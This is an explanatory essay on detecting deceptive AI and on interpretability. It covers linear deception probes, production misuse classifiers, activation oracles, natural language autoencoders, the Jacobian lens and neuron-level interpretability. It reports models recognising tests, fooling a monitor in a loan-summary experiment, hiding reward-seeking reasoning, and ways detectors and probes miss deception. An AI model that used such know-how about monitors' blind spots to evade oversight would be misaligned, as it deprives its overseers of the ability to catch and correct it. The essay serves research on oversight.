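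The report lists as a limitation that models may know they are being tested without researchers noticing. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its measures of this awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If they do, the behavioural evidence is weaker, and the models could also know more about gaps in the monitoring.

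METR published a review of this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

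So METR's agreement is not an endorsement of Anthropic's internal checks. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low even if no one could detect the plan. METR's overall judgment would have been much the same whether internal methods worked well or badly.

Mythos 5.2 soon weakened the argument somewhat. Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considered the new model better at acting covertly, though not by enough to overturn its claim about covert abilities. Anthropic also accepted that the model's greater capabilities had reduced the support from its alignment assessment. It left its overall rating at low because it thought the conclusion had more support than it needed. Zvi tentatively agreed with the rating but worried that a company that reports only changes since the last model may dismiss each small change in turn and rely on an old argument for too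 long. As models become more capable, the argument will have to depend more on the alignment assessment, and Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its models are recognising the assessment's tests more often.

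## Can reading a model's activations catch deception?

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so developers want a lie detector that also works in ordinary use. The option that needs the least compute is a linear probe trained on the model's activations from honest and deceptive answers. The probe can also score answers whose truth nobody can check.

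### Probes for lies

In the much-cited *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception by contrasting a model's activations under instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. They then tested the probes on other kinds of deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that has traded on inside information, and its manager asks whether it knew anything. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on unfamiliar examples, meaning they nearly always gave a deceptive answer a higher deception score than an honest one.

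In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained similar probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under instructions to tell the truth or to lie, and the probes scored at least 0.998. But when the largest model answered in an unusual style, such as a pirate's or a poet's, its probe did no better than chance. Adding four such styles to the training data raised the probe's score to 0.983 on four other styles that were not in its training data. So this weakness came from narrow training data, and developers can fix it if they think of the right variations to include.

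Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes distinguished these answers from honest ones as well as they distinguished real lies. They may have been detecting an intention to deceive, as Kumar suggests, but a probe that only recognised prompts asking for lies would have produced the same result.

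The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, the probe for instructed lies scored only 0.147 on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. Reversing the probe's verdicts would give a score of 0.853, so the activations still contained plenty of useful information, and the low score doesn't show that the model has learned to hide what it knows. But a developer without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse the verdicts. Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception. The results are good evidence against a direction that works for all kinds of lies, though one direction can be enough for one kind, since each of these probes is itself a single direction.

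Deception is harder to detect in models that learned it because their training rewarded it, and several studies have reported that probes fail on such models. Training a model against a detector may also teach it to deceive in ways the detector misses.

### Which answers are lies?

Researchers need known examples of lies to test a lie detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough. The dangerous kind of lie is strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Three other behaviours can look much the same.

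The model may be acting out of habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It could have planned this or picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. To find out which, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts.

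Or the model may be playing a role. A popular honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer began "I snap to attention" and went on like a scene from a novel. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like the test's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience, so a detector that didn't flag Gemini's answer might be working correctly.

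The prompt may also have changed how Gemini represented itself. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, getting it to say otherwise was very hard. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If Gemini did represent itself as Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was a mistake, and labelling it as a lie would make the test invalid.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, focuses on lies, which it defines as statements that the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A detector of false statements could also miss deception that uses only true ones, as a selectively critical loan summary might. An early version of one of the benchmark's tests asked a biology question and added that a correct answer would help the user build a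 weapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was doing so on purpose, which is not really an attempt to deceive. The benchmark's developers have since changed that test.

Researchers can be much more confident that a model is being deceptive when it writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive someone. But if all the deceptive examples used to train a detector contain a written plan, the detector may learn to recognise written plans instead of deception. It would then fail when a model deceives without writing down a plan, which is when people need the detector most.

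### Rare lies and many false alarms

Even with perfect labels, an excellent AUROC can be misleading because it doesn't depend on how rare deception is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are deceptive, and that a detector flags 95% of them and 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 deceptive conversations and 9,999 honest ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be correct. The developer couldn't even tell from the number of alarms that any conversations were deceptive, because a million honest conversations would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take 100.

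A second check can make the same detector useful. Suppose a slower, more expensive check examines only the flagged conversations, catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, few enough for people to read all of them. The second check misses about ten deceptive conversations that the detector caught, but the developer pays to run it on only about 1% of conversations.

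The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If stories about liars can set off both the probe and the second check, the second check might confirm half of the false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would then be correct.

A detector is also far more useful when people already have reason to suspect deception. If investigators have narrowed their search to 200 conversations, half of them deceptive, the original detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag one, without a second check.

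### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested this two-stage design on a different problem, detecting users who want help with something dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the service, while a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

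The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, which fails when the prompt is long. Suppose that the ten tokens of a harmful request score +10 each, and that 900,000 tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe lets the prompt through. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this case is +10. The table gives error rates in percent:

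| Error | Simple averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
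| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The preferred probe had an error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash, on a combined measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. (The paper says that another of its probes beats every language model tested, but its detailed results put Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead.) Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% or so gave the best results, with a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. A determined attacker can still disguise a request and often get it past them.

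Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how a linear probe reads Claude's activations while it writes. The probe's score is smoothed over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. When the score passes a threshold, a small language model reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

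Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model's score

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. It needed 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's previous system. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

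The probe helped partly because it made different mistakes from the small language model. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the small model's than a second language model's scores did. The refusal rate doesn't show how many of the 500 refusals were justified, because that also depends on how many people were actually asking for help with weapons.

These systems are good evidence that probes can be accurate enough and need little enough compute for everyday use. But misuse is easier to detect than deception, because experts can usually read a request and decide whether it is harmful. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believed and was trying to do, which researchers find hard to label.

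### Activation oracles

A probe gives a score for one property that somebody has chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a question with some placeholder tokens in front of it, and at each placeholder they add an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h:

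h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different sources have a similar effect. The researchers then train the copy on about a million examples with known answers. These are questions about the original model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the activation.

One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier white-box method managed 4%. On models that follow a secret instruction, it scored 59% to the earlier method's 52%. It matched or beat the best alternative, including black-box methods, on three of four such auditing tasks. However, it wasn't trained to express doubt, so it often gives a definite answer when it is guessing.

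An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the text that the original model was reading, without revealing anything the model had worked out for itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a version without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracles must therefore have been getting some information that wasn't in the prompt, but not very reliably.

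The question itself can cause an oracle to give a wrong answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They also found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score on their tests by ten percentage points. An investigator who asks "Is the model hiding something?" could easily get a plausible but false answer.

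### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, the tool behind the descriptions in Anthropic's Mythos Preview audit, don't need a question. They consist of two copies of the model. The first, V, writes a description of an activation h, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the difference as small as possible:

Loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

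This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of text in the middle instead of a list of features. The rebuilt activations account for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the real ones. The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

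The tool has helped to separate deception from other explanations. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict and hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account, showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator and relied more on its own result than on the calculator's.

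However, the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. But they could only measure this for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself, and there is no similar way to check whether a model suspected it was being tested. A description might correctly pick up the theme of cheating but wrongly add that the model was planning to cheat, when the model was only reading about someone else who did.

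The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Covering every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is therefore impractical. The tool is much better suited to investigating a few suspicious conversations than to monitoring millions.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single words, which leaves less room for invention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation h would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, then multiply:

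Word scores = W × J × h

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final-layer activation into a score for each possible next token. The formula leaves out a normalising step. The highest scores go to words that this activation would generally make the model more likely to output, now or later. The older logit lens uses the same formula without J, so it treats an early-layer activation as if it came from the last layer.

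In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". They then replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model said that it had been thinking of rugby. Across many such swaps, the new word became one of the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

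The lens can miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the past tense, it chose the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. The part of an activation that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variation, and the lens can only list words that are single tokens. So an auditor can't conclude that the model isn't tricking anyone just because "trick" doesn't appear in the lens.

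It also isn't clear how widely the method works. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are far smaller and older than Claude, which may explain the difference. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade that takes few resources, and another points out that it shows which concepts are present but reveals little about how the model computes them. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring with a small list of words adds almost no compute to text generation.

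### What a clean result is worth

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that methods like these make mistakes, produce results that usually can't be checked against a known truth, and are especially bad at proving that deception is absent. Investigators can learn a good deal from a positive finding, but much less from a negative one.

A detector's alarm is more reliable evidence than the absence of one, largely because investigators don't know how often the detector misses lies. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model lied to them about an incident, and they believe their detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. An alarm would raise the chance of a lie to 91%, and no alarm would lower it to 0.6%. Now suppose this is an unfamiliar kind of lie, and the detector catches only half of such lies. An alarm still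 raises the chance to 85%, but with no alarm the chance is 5%, about nine times higher than the investigators think.

A positive finding can also mislead if the detector raises too many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 20% of honest answers instead of 1%, an alarm raises the chance of deception to only 35%. Tools whose output includes made-up details could easily be that unreliable on an unfamiliar case. Investigators can check a positive finding by altering the activation, but they can't check a negative finding this way because they haven't identified an activation to alter.

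Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a misleading negative result from their tool. In a scenario that tempted Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, the tool detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it in writing. They had sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, and the tool sometimes found no sign of awareness even in tokens right next to the written remarks.

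Nanda favors using several imperfect methods together, including black-box ones. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring but work.

The value of white-box methods depends on how much other methods miss, which is changing. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues could still write that the most sophisticated deception known in language models relied on written reasoning. The following year, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a note in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the unwritten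 reasoning affected its choice, though the behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The tool also found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. These results come from one model, so they don't establish a trend. Smith and colleagues had already described a trend of models becoming able to do more reasoning in the computation behind a single token, without writing anything down, but a model that can do this isn't necessarily hiding a plan.

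If the trend continues, activation-based detectors will become more valuable even if they don't improve. Suppose a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 90 of 100 deceptive acts, and a probe catches half of those the monitor misses. The probe adds five. If the monitor catches only 40 and the probe still catches half of the rest, the probe adds 30. But researchers have also found their most trustworthy examples of deception in written reasoning. With fewer of these examples, they will find it harder to measure how much deception their detectors miss, and so harder to judge how much to trust a detector that finds none.

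## How much of a large model can be understood?

A clean result from a lie detector would be more reassuring if researchers knew how much of the model they could read. They have no single measure of this. The figures they publish are usually one of these:

- the share of neurons or features that have a clear meaning
- the share of the variation in a model's activations that a set of features reproduces
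- the share of a model's behaviour that remains when researchers keep only the parts they can explain
- the share of prompts for which researchers can trace how the model reached its answer

A model can score high on one measure of understanding and low on another. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and researchers know what 900 of them, or 90%, mean. If each of the other 100 contributes six units of variation, and each of the 900 contributes one, the understood neurons account for 900 of 1,500 units, or 60%. A score based on behaviour could differ from both. If the 100 neurons deal only with Hungarian grammar, researchers could switch them off and the model would predict English text as well as before. On a test set that is nearly all English, the researchers would seem to have explained almost everything.

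Tracing is usually the hardest, because a single gap can prevent researchers from following the computation. If an answer depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they can follow the whole computation for only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of prompts. They would do better if the answer depended mostly on a few well-understood neurons.

Features can also have clear meanings that reveal little about the model. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the features scored about as high on common automated measures of interpretability as those from trained models. This may be because text has plenty of structure, which even random layers mostly preserve.

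### Why researchers became pessimistic

Sparse autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation unexplained at the layer that Anthropic's researchers studied in Claude 3 Sonnet. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that a large part of a neural network may be "dark matter" that nobody can observe. One possible reason is that some features are very rare. If a feature occurs once in ten billion tokens, an autoencoder trained on ten billion tokens would get about one example of it, which isn't enough to learn it.

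The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training run. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers that training started from. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only around 30% of them matched across runs. Two different lists of features can both be useful, but neither is the complete inventory that Elhage and colleagues hoped to check for safety.

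Researchers' labels for features could also be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

Circuit tracing produced some of the field's most admired explanations, but not reliably. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an example from March 2025 in which Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Anthropic's researchers expected it to look for a rhyme when it got to the end of the second line, but they found that it was already considering rhymes at the line break and wrote the second line to end in "rabbit".

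The same researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. The researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much of Claude's everyday work the method could explain. The share would presumably be much lower for a programming task that runs to many thousands of tokens.

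### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata helped cause this pessimism as one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

Cammarata had looked at the neuron's grid of example images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what the cats and cars had in common. He then saw that they all contained a V shape. Cat faces are pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table, but Hindustan Times reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The images it doesn't respond to are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the ones it does, because almost any set of pictures has something in common. Head Topics' *New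 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would make a network much harder to read, because knowing one of a neuron's meanings wouldn't help in guessing the others. If Cammarata is right, researchers can mostly study a network's own neurons without first using an autoencoder to untangle them.

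Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he added newer design features that developers had invented to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't combine unrelated things.

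This is a good reason to think that poor learning made InceptionV1 messy. But Elhage and colleagues did produce superposition in their toy networks, and an image classifier may be an easier case than a language model.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Even by the most generous measure, only 1.7% of the neurons, or about 5,200, counted as interpretable. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

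The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The model is the same, so the higher figure can't come from newer models being easier to interpret. But Cammarata changed both the tools and the test. Deciding that a neuron has one main meaning is easier than writing a description that accurately predicts its activations, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement is real.

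His most quoted figure, 90%, concerns a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron in such a model adds this to the running total that later layers read:

Contribution = a × w

Here w is a fixed list of numbers and a is the neuron's activation. A positive activation adds w and a negative one subtracts it. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can respond to different things. Cammarata's preliminary audit found that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

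Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles in total, so even 2% of the poles is a large number. If the audit's percentages hold for the entire model, about 66,000 to 131,000 poles remain unexplained.

Counting poles also makes a model look more interpretable than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to tax law when positive and to bird migration when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects, but it is another reason not to compare the 90% with the 1.7%. Zvi also warns against treating the change from one figure to the other as a like-for-like improvement.

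The 90% figure also depends on how researchers treat weak activations. Qwen has a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, which could reasonably be counted as one job or several. Sometimes the tools were missing information. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often active when "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier text. Counting only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from fairly small samples. He would prefer that people treat all such figures as rough, and says he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

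### Testing neurons by what they do

Others had begun to return to neurons earlier in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as autoencoder features. If so, one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder disappears. They then traced circuits directly on neurons.

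Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire then tested several of his claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the few occasions when it is unusually active, which are also the easiest for people to describe.

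The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions. A language model that had read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. For a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

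The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because the comparison was with random text. Someone could score well with the description "Colorado" even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains. The simulation test is much closer to the kind Gao wants, but Tigges and colleagues ran it on strong activations, where neurons are most predictable. Replacing all of a model's neurons at once would let the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One that responds to Colorado also responds, more rarely, to "tornado".

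Their sparsity figure came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test dropped neurons from each model until the model's error had risen by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token.

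Even a small share of unexplained neuron activity matters to anyone who wants to trace a computation. Suppose Qwen3-32B needs 20% of its neurons, or about 330,000, for a typical token. If 2 to 4% of those were active at a pole that nobody understands, the token would depend on roughly 6,600 to 13,000 unexplained contributions. Most of them might be unimportant, but researchers would have to show that.

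### One job by which standard?

Whether a neuron has a single function depends on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it contributes to the output. Past work mostly looked at what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, instead uses the Jacobian lens to identify which words a neuron's output promotes. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

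In the cases researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so they don't have to learn a new code for each layer. Facts are still spread across many neurons, and researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read how the model recalls it.

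This independently supports Cammarata, but on a narrower point, because a neuron can contribute one concept at a time and still have several uses. The lens also identifies only concepts that are single tokens, so it could miss a second contribution that has no single-token name.

Neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They need no further training, so they are useful when there are no labelled examples.

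Nanda was less impressed by Cammarata's essay. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Two people could disagree about this even if they accepted the same data. For example, Cammarata thinks the "iy" neuron has one meaning that has branched, but someone stricter could count three meanings.

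A better question would be whether a short description predicts what the neuron does. A description that lists three meanings is fine if it predicts well, and "V shapes" would be a poor description if the neuron ignored most V shapes. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than the 90% figure, even though they cover less of what a neuron does.

Nanda's worry that harmless-looking neurons could combine into a harmful plan is harder to answer. Suppose an AI sales assistant has one neuron for elderly customers and another for the last week of the month, and it quotes a higher price when both fire. An auditor reading the list of neurons would see nothing wrong, because each neuron has an innocent meaning and the problem is in how later layers combine them. Qwen3-32B has more than five trillion possible pairs of poles, and a plan could involve many more than two poles.

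Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as it accumulates. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be, and thinks it might be easier to understand all of a network than only the parts people care about most. On this view, "deception" is only a rough starting point, and researchers would find many smaller mechanisms underneath it. Olah makes a similar case for starting with small circuits. Cammarata's most optimistic conclusion is that neurons might be most of what researchers need, which he calls highly speculative.

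The audits so far don't settle this. Tigges and colleagues make a start by examining how other neurons drive each neuron and use its output, but describing individual neurons well is different from predicting what thousands of them will do together. The percentages also leave out attention heads, which circuit tracing has struggled to explain.

### Training models to be easier to read

Developers could also design models to be easier to understand. In 2022, Anthropic researchers changed the function that neurons apply to their inputs. People could then quickly form a clear idea of what 60% of the neurons responded to, up from 35%, and the model performed about as well as before. But the change may have made other features harder to find, so a larger share of understandable neurons doesn't necessarily mean that people understand more of the model.

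In 2025, Gao's team at OpenAI took the more drastic approach of training small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so researchers have far fewer paths through the network to check.

In one task, the model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The model still did the task when the researchers removed everything outside this circuit, and it failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. Across their tasks, the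 circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost at least $10 billion. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the team had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is more encouraging because it became readable through changes that developers wanted anyway. Nobody has shown that a leading language model could become that readable so easily.

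Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao's team also tried training one as a readable counterpart to an existing dense model, with learned links between their layers. Researchers could then study a mechanism in the sparse model and make the matching change in the dense one. The results were preliminary. Auditors who relied on the sparse model would still have to show that the dense one computes in the same way. The replacement models used in circuit tracing have the same problem.

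## Would the methods still work on models more capable than people?

Researchers developed most of these methods on language models, which learned their concepts largely from human writing. A model much more capable than people could break three assumptions that the methods rely on:

- The model's concepts have names that people would recognise.
- The model stores those concepts as simple directions in its activations.
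- The model does nothing to make itself hard to read.

Many interpretability tools, from feature labels to natural language autoencoders, describe a model in words. If a model had a concept that people had never put into words, these tools would at best return the nearest familiar word, which might fit most inputs but be wrong about the few that matter.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

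The best evidence on new concepts comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's top players.

For each concept, the researchers looked for a direction v in the activations:

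Minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to conditions set by examples

Roughly, the conditions require examples of the concept to score higher along v than other examples. Keeping the sum small removes irrelevant detail. The researchers then kept only directions containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only concepts that another AI agent could learn from example positions.

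Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the players gained five, three, two and one correct answers. The sample is small and has no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players could also have got used to the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play.

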